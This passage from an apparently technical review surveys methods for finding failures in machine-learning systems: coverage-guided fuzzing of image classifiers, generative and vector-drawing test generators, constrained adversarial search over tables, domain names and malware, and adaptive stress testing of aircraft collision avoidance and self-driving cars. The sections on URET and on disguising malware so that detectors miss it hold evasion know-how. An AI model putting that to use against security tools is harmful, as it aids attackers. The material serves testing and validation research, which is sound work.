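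DeepXplore searches for wrong answers and inactive neurons at the same time. It needs several networks trained for the same task, which all give a seed image the class *c*. The program picks one network *j* and one inactive neuron *n*, and changes the image *x* to maximise:

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*)

*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to class *c*, and the sum runs over all the networks except *j*. The first term keeps those networks at their original answer, the second pushes network *j* away from it, and the third raises the output of the inactive neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The search follows the gradient of the whole expression, under constraints that keep the image plausible, such as allowing only lighting changes. In tests on 15 networks, the search produced a failing input in about one second on a laptop. Its inputs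 also activated about a third more neurons than the same number of random or adversarial images.

For many realistic alterations, including rain and snow, Pei and colleagues found the gradient difficult to compute. Fuzzers avoid the problem by altering images at random and using coverage only as feedback. Two tools established this approach for neural networks in 2018: TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, and DeepHunter, by Xie and colleagues. The loop is simple:

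1. Pick an image from a queue of seeds.
2. Alter it at random and run the target on the result.
3. If the label is wrong, store the image as a failure.
4. If the label is right but the image has increased coverage, add it to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise discard it.

TensorFuzz alters images by adding noise, according to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024). DeepHunter also shifts, rotates and blurs them, and can use several measures of coverage. Later tools choose their alterations more selectively. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) divides the image into regions and treats each choice of region and alteration as a move in a game. It chooses moves using the kind of tree search found in game-playing programs. The score is the increase in coverage, and the game ends when the image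 differs too much from the original.

### How testers calculate coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Suppose a small sign classifier has four neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and two images produce these outputs:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at noon | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
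| Stop sign at dusk | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The noon image activates neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 50%. The dusk image adds neuron 3 and raises coverage to 75%, so a fuzzer that had produced it from the noon image would keep it, even if the classifier still labeled it "stop".

A finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into *k* equal sections and gives the percentage of sections that the tests reach. If each range runs from 0 to 1 and *k* is 5, the four neurons have 20 sections. The two images reach seven of them, so coverage is 35%.

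Surprise coverage depends on how far test inputs lie from the training data, measured between the network's activations for each image. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the nearest training image in the class the network predicts. The surprise score is the distance to that image divided by the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour in any other class. If the first distance is 3 and the second is 10, the score is 0.3. Another test image with a first distance of 12 and the same second distance scores 1.2. The tester divides the range of possible scores, say from 0 to 2, into four equal buckets. The two scores fall into the first and third buckets, so surprise coverage is 50%.

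These measures are all coverage criteria. Demir and colleagues explain that a coverage criterion divides the possible inputs into classes that should behave alike and counts the classes with at least one test. In ordinary software, two inputs that follow the same path through the code often behave alike, but experiments are needed to determine whether the same is true of two images that activate the same neurons.

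### The dispute over neuron coverage

In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing neural networks, and later evidence casts doubt on it. Riccio and Tonella summarise experiments in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily come with more failures and could lead a generator to produce less natural images. They also cite Dola and colleagues, who found that invalid inputs raise coverage scores. A fuzzer that keeps any input that increases coverage may therefore favour invalid ones.

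An ordinary test set can also activate every neuron, as one did for a collection of PDF malware in experiments by Pei and colleagues. Neuron coverage then cannot show that any other test set is better, whatever failures that set finds.

Pei and colleagues defended the measure with an experiment on 200 pairs of MNIST digits. Pairs with the same label shared more active neurons than pairs with different labels, which suggests that neurons reflect something about the rules a network has learned. But this does not show that activating a new neuron makes a new failure more likely. Other researchers responded to the critics by changing the measure. One proposal, called neural coverage, takes the distribution of the neurons' outputs into account. Later critics found that adding tests can reduce this coverage and that reordering the tests can change it, neither of which should happen with a coverage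 measure.

A more direct measure of a test set is whether its results distinguish the original network from copies with deliberately inserted faults. According to Riccio and Tonella, generators guided by this measure can expose more real faults than those guided by neuron coverage. However, it takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to create many faulty networks and run the tests on all of them.

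*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies and lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. This makes many of the tools hard to judge, because if coverage does not predict useful failures, a tool that raises it more may be no better at testing. Li and colleagues report coverage gains of about 12% on a large network and 40% on small ones, and Demir and colleagues also present higher coverage as their main result.

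### Seeds and run times in 84 fuzzing campaigns

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of these settings. It combined three ways of choosing seeds with seven coverage criteria on MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, for 84 configurations. Each campaign ran for up to 15,000 iterations and started from every test image that the network labelled correctly. The alterations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness and contrast, without the tight limit on pixel changes used in gradient attacks. After an automatic contrast adjustment to one SVHN image, the network labelled a 6 as a 5, although people can still read the digit easily.

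The three ways of choosing seeds differ in how they spread the work:

- TensorFuzz's strategy picks at random from six images: the five latest in the queue and one from anywhere in it.
- DeepHunter's strategy makes an image less likely to be chosen each time the fuzzer alters it. But it counts every altered copy separately, so the descendants of one photograph can still take up much of the campaign.
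- Equalized sampling, the new strategy, counts all alterations by original photograph and passes over a photograph that has had its share, by default 100.

On average, 7% of the seeds contributed to finding a failure with TensorFuzz's strategy, compared with 65% with DeepHunter's and 78% with equalized sampling. On CIFAR-100, equalized sampling used up to 99% of the seeds. It led DeepHunter's strategy by 83% to 65% on GTSRB, but only by 48.8% to 48.1% on SVHN. Vekariya and colleagues suspect that many SVHN seeds do not lead to new coverage. The length of the campaigns may also matter, because SVHN supplied 24,166 seeds, and if each iteration picks one, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of them.

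Run times depended heavily on the coverage criterion. Campaigns were fastest with latent space class dispersion, taking 128 minutes on average. This criterion measures only how far an image's activations lie from the average for its class. Two versions of surprise coverage took about 150 minutes. Neuron coverage took almost 19 hours, and k-multisection coverage, with 1,500 sections per neuron, took more than two days. On CIFAR-100, a single k-multisection campaign ran for six and a half days.

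The criteria that required more computation helped very little. In most cases, a campaign guided by one criterion scored about as well on the others as campaigns guided by those criteria. On CIFAR-100, the campaign guided by class dispersion reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, while the campaign guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8%. The campaign guided by neuron coverage did even worse on its own criterion, ending with the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven campaigns on every dataset.

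These differences are only a few percentage points, but they suggest the criteria hardly guided the search. Every configuration used some form of coverage guidance, so the study cannot show how well a fuzzer would have done without it.

### What the retraining gains measure

Vekariya and colleagues collected about 1.5 million failures from some 54,000 seeds. They retrained each network on the failures from one coverage criterion and tested it on failures from the others.

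| Dataset | Accuracy on fuzzed failures before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.7% | 89.4% |
| SVHN | 7.1% | 68.6% |
| GTSRB | 1.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 85.4% |

The average gain is 77.5 percentage points. The starting values are low because the fuzzer had selected images that the networks got wrong. Before retraining, the traffic-sign network was 99.7% accurate on its ordinary test set.

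The networks had not seen the held-out images, but the same fuzzing process had produced both those and the training images. All the campaigns applied the same set of alterations to the same test photographs, so a network might train on a foggy version of a sign and then be tested on a darker version of the same sign. The gain therefore shows that the networks learned to handle this fuzzer's output. Testing whether they also became better at recognising signs in real fog would require photographs of signs taken in fog.

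The check for side effects has a related weakness. It measured accuracy on the original test images after the networks had trained on altered copies of them. Vekariya and colleagues treat this test set as independent because the networks did not train on it directly. Accuracy on it fell by only 0.37 points on average, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by more than 3.6 points. Retraining normally corrects some of a network's errors and introduces others. Here, the seeds were the images the network already classified correctly, so training on their altered copies probably helped prevent new errors.

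The same overlap complicates the comparison of seed strategies. Networks retrained on the failures from TensorFuzz's strategy lost an average of 21 points on the original test images, and almost 43 points on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues plausibly attribute the loss to overfitting on a small number of photographs. But a strategy that uses more seeds also puts more of the test photographs into the training data, which could inflate its networks' scores. A separate test set that supplied no seeds would distinguish between these explanations.

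### Searching inside a generative model

Other tools alter the latent vector, the list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. Changing one number in the latent vector for an image of a 5 may give the digit a different slant or a longer tail, whereas changing a few pixels at random adds noise.

Sinvad, a tool by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, creates test images by changing the latent vectors of a generative model. As Riccio and Tonella describe it, the program adds a random value to one element of a latent vector, turns the new vector into an image, and runs the target classifier on that image. Its objective is either to make a wrong answer more probable, as measured by the probabilities the target returns, or to raise surprise coverage. It keeps the vectors that bring it closer to that objective and changes them again. The generative model can be a variational autoencoder, which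 learns to compress images into latent vectors and restore them, or a generative adversarial network. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps, can serve the same purpose if the tester varies its starting noise.

The feature-perturbation method in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* instead changes the output of the generative model's early layers, where single values correspond to larger features of the image. Unlike Sinvad, it keeps those values within the range that occurred in training.

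These methods can move much further from the original than a pixel search can, but they may change what the picture shows. For example, a smooth path through the latent space from a 5 towards images the classifier labels as 6 will often pass through images that really are sixes.

### Editing a description of the input

DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella, alters images of handwritten digits without a trained generative model. It converts a digit into a vector drawing, which describes the strokes by a small set of control points. It then moves the points slightly, redraws the digit as an image and gives it to the classifier.

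The search aims to map the frontier of the classifier's behaviour, the region where a small change to the drawing turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It also rewards variety, to avoid returning many near-identical digits. The resulting map is more informative to a developer than a list of failures. If the classifier fails only on barely readable digits, the frontier is roughly where it should be, but if it fails when one stroke is slightly lengthened, the frontier is too close to normal handwriting.

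A few strokes describe a digit well, but a photograph of a pizza has no comparably simple description. Riccio and Tonella also applied DeepJanus to a self-driving task and to predicting where a person is looking.

### Tables, text and program files

Most classifiers in banks and security companies work on data other than images. A mortgage classifier reads a table row with an income, a loan amount and a property category, and a malware detector reads a program file. Small numerical changes make no sense for a property category. Some values also depend on others. If a search doubles the loan but leaves the income and the loan-to-income ratio unchanged, it produces an application that cannot exist.

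Another difficulty arises when the raw input is converted into features before it reaches the model. A malware detector, for example, converts a file into a list of features such as its length and the libraries it uses. A gradient can show which features to change, but there may be no working program with the resulting combination. Pei and colleagues dealt with this for Android apps by letting DeepXplore add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions, but never remove any, so that the app kept working.

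URET, a toolkit from IBM (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), handles such restrictions in general form. It searches a graph in which each node is a possible input and each edge is a change the user allows. The user also supplies the dependencies, for example a function that recalculates the loan-to-income ratio after every change. The objective is usually the classifier's loss, as in the projected-gradient attack, but URET increases it by choosing among the allowed changes and needs no gradient.

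One of their test cases is a classifier that detects domain names invented by malware. Such programs generate addresses like "lfjx.com" to contact their operators. The permitted alterations are to insert, replace or delete a letter or digit, up to three times. The simplest form of the search has these steps:

1. Make every permitted change to the name. For a name of four letters, there are about 320 different results.
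2. Run the classifier on each result and calculate the loss.
3. Keep the three names with the highest loss and repeat the process from each of them.
4. Stop when the classifier takes a name for a legitimate one, or after three changes.

After the first round, each further round takes around a thousand runs of the classifier. The toolkit therefore also has quicker ways to choose a change, such as a table of the changes that worked best on a training sample. These find fewer failures because they don't involve testing each possible change first.

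Eykholt and colleagues illustrate why the restrictions matter. They trained a classifier on altered features from an image-style attack and tested it on real inputs that URET had altered. Its accuracy on these rose only from 19% to 29%, and its accuracy on normal inputs fell from 92% to 82%. Many of the altered features may not have matched any possible input, so the classifier may have partly learned to resist impossible attacks.

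In another experiment, researchers disguised malware, without breaking the programs, so that an open-source detector accepted it. They then uploaded the files to VirusTotal, which checks files with more than 60 antivirus products. On average, the products detected 82% of the original files but only 58% of the disguised ones, and the weakest product detected 6% of the disguised files. This result is more relevant to practice than most results on MNIST, because the products were real and an attacker could have done the same, but it doesn't show how many attackers do.

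### How many of the failures are real

The validity study by Riccio and Tonella compares the main image generators on equal terms: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, feature perturbations and DeepJanus. DLFuzz adds faint noise to an image to raise neuron coverage and the chance of a wrong answer. Each generator produced 100 failing images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from images of the digit 5. All except DeepJanus, which had no suitable description for ImageNet, also produced 20 failing ImageNet images, starting from images of pizza.

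Two people said what each image showed or that it did not belong to the domain. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid, followed by the percentage of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
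| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Sinvad's result on SVHN shows how misleading a count of failures can be. About 90% of its images looked like proper house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of the recorded failures were real. In the other valid images, the search had turned the 5 into a different digit, and the classifier's label may well have been correct.

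The figures are rough because they cover one class per task and only 20 ImageNet images per generator. The study also left out images on which the two people disagreed. On SVHN, these were between a quarter and a third of the images, and presumably the most ambiguous ones.

Hiring people to judge images is expensive, so the study also tested two automatic validators. Both use an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the training images, and they reject any new image that it reconstructs badly. They agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but made large errors in both directions. On MNIST, both validators accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's images, compared with 81% for people, largely because the images no longer had a perfectly black background. On SVHN, they rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white digits, although people could read most of them. On ImageNet, they accepted everything,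 including images by Sinvad that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts.

The mistaken rejections are a serious problem for a platform that looks for edge cases, because filtering with these validators could discard the failures its developers most need to see. The validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data, while people judge whether they can recognise what it shows. A person can easily recognise a stop sign under snow, but a validator may reject it if it looks unlike anything in the training data.

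The generators with the most reliable labels were mostly those that change pixels, a method Riccio and Tonella consider better suited to security testing than to functional testing. Their images stayed recognisable because they hardly differed from the seeds, which also meant that they tested little that was new. Riccio and Tonella suggest using a generative model to produce new images, a validator to remove the invalid ones, and a pixel search that starts from the rest. They also call for checks that each image still matches its label, which the automatic validators do not provide.

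Checking whether failing inputs are valid may matter more as classifiers improve. In an earlier experiment, Riccio and Tonella found that failing inputs were more likely to be invalid for a high-quality system than for a poor one. A search has to distort an image further to fool a good classifier, so a person may no longer recognise it.

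## Simulation studies of vehicles and aircraft

An image classifier fails on a single picture, whereas a vehicle usually fails over several seconds. Suppose an automated car underestimates a pedestrian's speed for a fifth of a second. The next measurement normally corrects the error before it has any effect, but a second error at the wrong moment can make the car brake too late. A discovery platform for vehicles therefore has to search for sequences of events. Even if only ten disturbances are possible each second, a 50-second encounter can unfold in 10⁵⁰ ways.

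The target's behaviour also changes the sequence. If the car brakes in the third second, the gaps around it are different in the fourth, and a disturbance that would have caused a crash may now be harmless. Generators for such targets therefore often run inside a simulator and choose disturbances one step at a time.

Failures are easier to recognise in vehicle simulations than in image tests, since a program can measure whether two simulated vehicles touched. Judging whether a failure matters is harder. A generator that controls other road users can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it reveals nothing about the software. If the generator controls only the sensor noise, the traffic situation can stay easy, and a crash shows how much measurement error the software tolerates.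 Weather can affect both the driving situation and the sensors, because a wet road lengthens the braking distance and heavy rain degrades the camera image.

### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Adaptive stress testing deals with unavoidable crashes by searching for likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such an agent. Here the agent is the generator, rather than the car or robot as it normally is, and the target stays fixed. The state *s* contains the positions and speeds of everything in the simulation, along with the target's internal values. The action is a disturbance *x*, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's sudden acceleration.

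The developers supply a model *p*(*x* | *s*) of how likely each disturbance is in each state. The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) · *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) · … · *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

provided that the state after the last disturbance is a failure. The reward turns this into something an agent can learn from:

- At every step before the end, the agent receives log *p*(*x* | *s*), so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
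- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a constant, which developers generally set to zero.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of the densities ranks the sequences in the same order as multiplying the densities. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with a density of 0.1 each, and another needs two with a density of 0.5 and one with 0.001. The totals are −6.9 and −8.3, so the crash with three slightly unusual disturbances scores higher than the one with a single very unusual disturbance. A run in which two aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart loses another 2,000 points, so it scores lower than almost any failure.

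Many simulators do not expose their state. The collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with hidden memory, so they could not save a situation and return to it. They instead let the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so the agent can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, however, so the agent can't improve a seed by changing it slightly and can only learn which opening sequences of seeds tend to lead to high rewards.

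It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that DeepSmartFuzzer borrowed from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of seeds, and one iteration goes as follows:

1. Start at the root and follow the tree. At a point visited *N* times, try a new seed if fewer than *kN*^α seeds have been tried there. With the values Lee and colleagues used (*k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.
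2. Otherwise, reuse the seed with the highest score. The score is the average total reward that followed this seed, plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has chosen it.
3. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path. Store the sequence if it is the best so far.

The result is a list of seeds, and anyone with the simulator can replay it to reproduce the failure exactly.

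### Near collisions with ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the older standard, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X as members of its validation team. They counted it as a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

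For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model built on radar data from US airspace, choosing situations likely to become dangerous. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, and the pilots always obeyed its instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. Until the pilots responded, the search could choose their movements as disturbances. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, it found a near collision in 18 of the 100. For encounters between three aircraft, the researchers started the aircraft on a circle, flying towards its centre, and the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

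They also compared the tree search with random simulation on the two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Random simulation found no near collisions, even with around 40 minutes per encounter, while the tree search found more the longer it ran. This is good evidence that search finds failures sooner than sampling when each test starts from a given situation.

The 18% is an attack success rate, not a failure rate. A later prototype had a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a thousand times lower, in a separate evaluation with almost six million random encounters from the same airspace model.

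Many near collisions resulted from bad timing. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed the first aircraft to climb when it was above the second. The two crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the first aircraft began its climb from below, towards the second. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the second delay left too little time, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, a pilot initially flew against the instruction, or suddenly dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely underneath. Lee and colleagues think such dives are even rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that the real system gives pilots before any instruction.

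The three-aircraft tests produced a more useful failure. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft sends the other a direction to avoid. When one aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In some of the simulated encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same vertical rate to follow, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The search had rediscovered a real design weakness without using any information about how the coordination worked.

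The coordination failure had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the crossing failure 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. These densities can help rank failures, but they are not the probabilities of these encounters, because each describes one exact path out of infinitely many similar ones.

### Running two systems on the same seeds

Lee and colleagues developed differential adaptive stress testing to find where a new system performs worse than the one it replaces. The method runs two simulators in parallel, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline, and feeds the same seeds to both. The aircraft experience identical disturbances until the two systems act differently. The reward rises if the tested system fails and falls if the baseline fails. When neither fails, the reward is higher for runs in which the aircraft come close to a near collision under the tested system but stay far apart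 under the baseline.

The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best paths from each encounter, and 28 of these 27,000 paths contained a near collision. They then searched for the reverse and found 39 near collisions in which only TCAS failed. The ACAS X failures came from 10 different starting situations and the TCAS failures from 22. These counts are more informative than the path totals because paths from the same start can be close variants of one another.

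Both results favour ACAS X, as did the large random simulations, where it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters. The search was most useful for the individual cases it found. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, and it issued 52% fewer alerts on one large set of encounters. But the search found that when an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, ACAS X gave its instructions too late to keep the aircraft apart, while TCAS gave them early enough.

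TCAS had trouble when pilots responded late. In one encounter, two aircraft approached head-on at nearly the same altitude, and each instruction took effect only after they had swapped places vertically. They crossed in altitude three times before the near collision. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by giving its instructions slightly earlier and keeping to them.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

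*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. It replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. This found failures that were more likely to occur, and it took less computation. Applying the method to cars also exposed two weaknesses.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. The generator controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the cars' measurements of them. In all 25 failures they asked for, the first car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked into it. The car could not have prevented this, and the 24 failures after the first were of little use. The likelihood term did not help, because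 this behavior was not especially improbable under the simple model of pedestrians.

One of the researchers' remedies was to reward variety. They measured how far the path of each new failure lay from the paths of failures already found, and added that distance to the reward. With the same number of iterations, the search again returned 25 failures. The pedestrian caused 15 of them. In four others a car braked too little and came too close to a pedestrian, and in the remaining six the second car followed the first too closely. These ten useful failures were an improvement on the earlier search, which found none, but the other 60% were still unhelpful.

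Their other remedy was to count a crash only if the car had behaved improperly. To decide this, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everybody obeyed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance. If a vehicle reacts without delay, its safe distance from something ahead of it is

*d* = *v*₁² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front objects, *b*₁ is the braking required of the rear one, and *b*₂ is the hardest braking possible for the front one. A car travelling at 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle needs 9 metres, if it must brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. Once the distance falls below this limit in both directions, along the road and across it, the car has to brake. The search counts the share of time steps in which it broke the rules.

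In a test with one pedestrian, the original reward mostly led to crashes in which the car had behaved properly. With the new reward, the search accepted only crashes in which the car broke the rules, and in most of these it did so for more than a quarter of the time. These crashes were also more instructive. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

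The rules are part of the oracle, so their settings determine what counts as a failure. Corso and colleagues assumed an instant response because their simulated car had no delay. With a response time of half a second and the acceleration limit they chose, the safe distance in the example grows from 9 to about 15.5 metres, and some crashes previously classed as unavoidable may be classed as the car's fault. A blame rule can also discard crashes that a cautious driver would have prevented by slowing down earlier.

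The original reward also does not account for severity, so a near collision at 490 feet receives the same reward as one at 10 feet. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added severity to the reward for testing software that predicts an aircraft's path, so that the search prefers large failures among those that are reasonably likely.

### Estimating crash rates with adversarial traffic

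Adaptive stress testing returns individual failures, whereas a research group centred at the University of Michigan has used adversarial traffic to measure crash rates. This requires a model of normal traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built theirs from recordings of drivers around Ann Arbor. They selected highway driving in daylight on dry roads, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. For each traffic situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration). Once per second, the simulation picks a manoeuvre for every background vehicle at random, in proportion to these frequencies.

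A car can drive in simulated traffic for a very long time before anything dangerous happens. Importance sampling would speed this up, but its variance becomes extremely large if it changes the behaviour of hundreds of vehicles over many minutes. Feng and colleagues noticed that it doesn't need to change so many, because 91.5% of the people killed in US traffic crashes in 2018 died in crashes that involved only one or two vehicles. They therefore changed the behaviour of a selected vehicle only at critical moments, and let the traffic behave normally otherwise.

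At such a moment, the simulation picks each manoeuvre with a probability proportional to how often drivers choose it, multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash. For example, suppose the driver ahead of the target brakes hard in one case out of 1,000 and otherwise continues normally, and the risk of a crash is 10% after hard braking and 0.01% after normal driving. The two products are almost equal, so the simulated driver brakes hard about half the time, which is about 500 times as often as in normal traffic. To correct for this, a crash after hard braking counts as one five-hundredth of a crash.

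The crash risk of each manoeuvre is hard to learn because crashes are rare in the training data too. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* why ordinary training handles this rarity badly. A neural network learns from the average of small corrections, one for each example. If only one example in a million involves danger, the other 999,999 contribute mostly random variation, which obscures the useful signal.

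Liu and Feng prove that if the corrections from uncritical examples average zero, leaving those examples out doesn't change the expected value of the average correction or increase its variance. The sum of the remaining corrections must still be divided by the total number of examples. If squared corrections are also about equally large in both groups, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical examples, which means a millionfold reduction when one example in a million is critical.

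That assumption is plausible early in training, when the network's errors are mostly random, as Liu and Feng argue. It becomes less plausible if the network learns to give uncritical examples no correction, because they then add no noise and removing them saves only computing time. The critical examples must also include near misses, because a network that saw only crashes would never learn which reactions prevent them.

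Dense reinforcement learning, which the group published in *Nature* in 2023, applies this idea to traffic. The program deletes the non-critical moments from each recorded drive and joins the critical ones together, so that a crash directly follows the manoeuvres that led to it. According to Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the deleted parts are the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected. The network learns from the shortened drives which dangerous manoeuvres a background vehicle should make and when. The tests themselves run in continuous traffic, and the weights keep the estimated crash rate correct on average.

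The researchers tested the method on a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware. The car drove on Mcity's urban test track in Ann Arbor and on a highway track in Ypsilanti. All the vehicles around it were virtual. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. In its announcement, Mcity reported 99.99% fewer test miles, which would be a factor of 10,000.

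The baseline for these figures is random testing in the group's own simulation of normal traffic, continued until the estimate is equally precise. The figures therefore don't measure the method's speed relative to adaptive stress testing, any other search, or driving on public roads. If the same factors held for fatal crashes, they would reduce the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated to between 2,750 and 275,000. But those miles would establish the fatality rate only in the simulated traffic, and its accuracy for real roads would depend on how closely the simulation matched them.

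Members of the same group later described how the estimate can fail even if the traffic model is perfect. Testers do not know in advance how the target behaves, so they estimate crash risks with a surrogate, a stand-in driving model. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that the target may be unsafe in situations the surrogate handles well. The background vehicles will rarely create those situations, so the estimated crash rate is too low, as in the example with two failure regions. Yang and colleagues combine several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in. This covers more kinds of weakness, though a target can still have one that none of the surrogates share.

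### Crash records, scenario languages and world models

Generators also need starting situations. Developers often describe these as templates with ranges of values, such as a car that cuts in 5 to 30 metres ahead of the target at a speed up to 10 metres per second slower. Scenario languages such as Scenic let developers write these templates as short programs, with a probability distribution for each value. A search program can then look for values that cause a crash.

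Accident records are one source of templates. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed typical situations from a Chinese database of real crashes and tested Baidu's driving software Apollo in them. The search program found 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, more than random testing or a genetic algorithm did. It also found 96.8% of the crash scenarios and 92.1% of the near-crashes. The 84% is lower than both of these figures, so it can't be the combined rate for the two groups, and it is hard to interpret on its own. The experiment does show that accident records and deliberate search work well together. The records supply known situations, and the search varies them to find versions that a particular driving system can't handle.

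A language model can also write these templates, for instance by turning a police report into a scenario program. It can produce far more of them than a person can, but the probabilities it assigns to speeds and distances are guesses unless someone fits them to traffic data. The simulator can check that a program runs, but a program that runs may still not match the report.

Generative world models replace the simulator itself. They are neural networks that predict what a car's cameras will record next from recent images and the car's own actions. The British company Wayve presented one, GAIA-1, in 2023. Such a model can produce snow, glare or an unusual vehicle without anyone building a three-dimensional scene, which makes it attractive for testing perception. But it has the same problem as the image generators in the earlier experiments. If a pedestrian vanishes between two frames, the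 world model may have caused the target's mistake, and the system has no separate record of where the pedestrian really was. A conventional simulator always has this record, so its oracle is more reliable.

Traffic simulators have also become more elaborate. *TeraSim* (2025) generates adversarial traffic continuously and can combine several improbable events in one drive. The failures it finds depend on how the traffic and the driving system interact, so tests of two systems will usually reveal different failures. A fixed set of scenarios allows a fairer comparison because both systems face the same tests, but it misses weaknesses that nobody has written a scenario for.

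### From the simulator to the road

The most recent crash-rate estimate from this line of work comes from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), which tested Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source software, in randomised traffic on a route at Mcity. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles, compared with about one every 330,000 miles for average human drivers.

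The gap between this software and a human driver is a thousandfold, so the software would still be far worse even if the simulated traffic were ten times too dangerous. The accuracy of the traffic model matters much more for a commercial system whose crash rate is close to the human one, because an error of that size would determine whether the system appears safer than a human driver.

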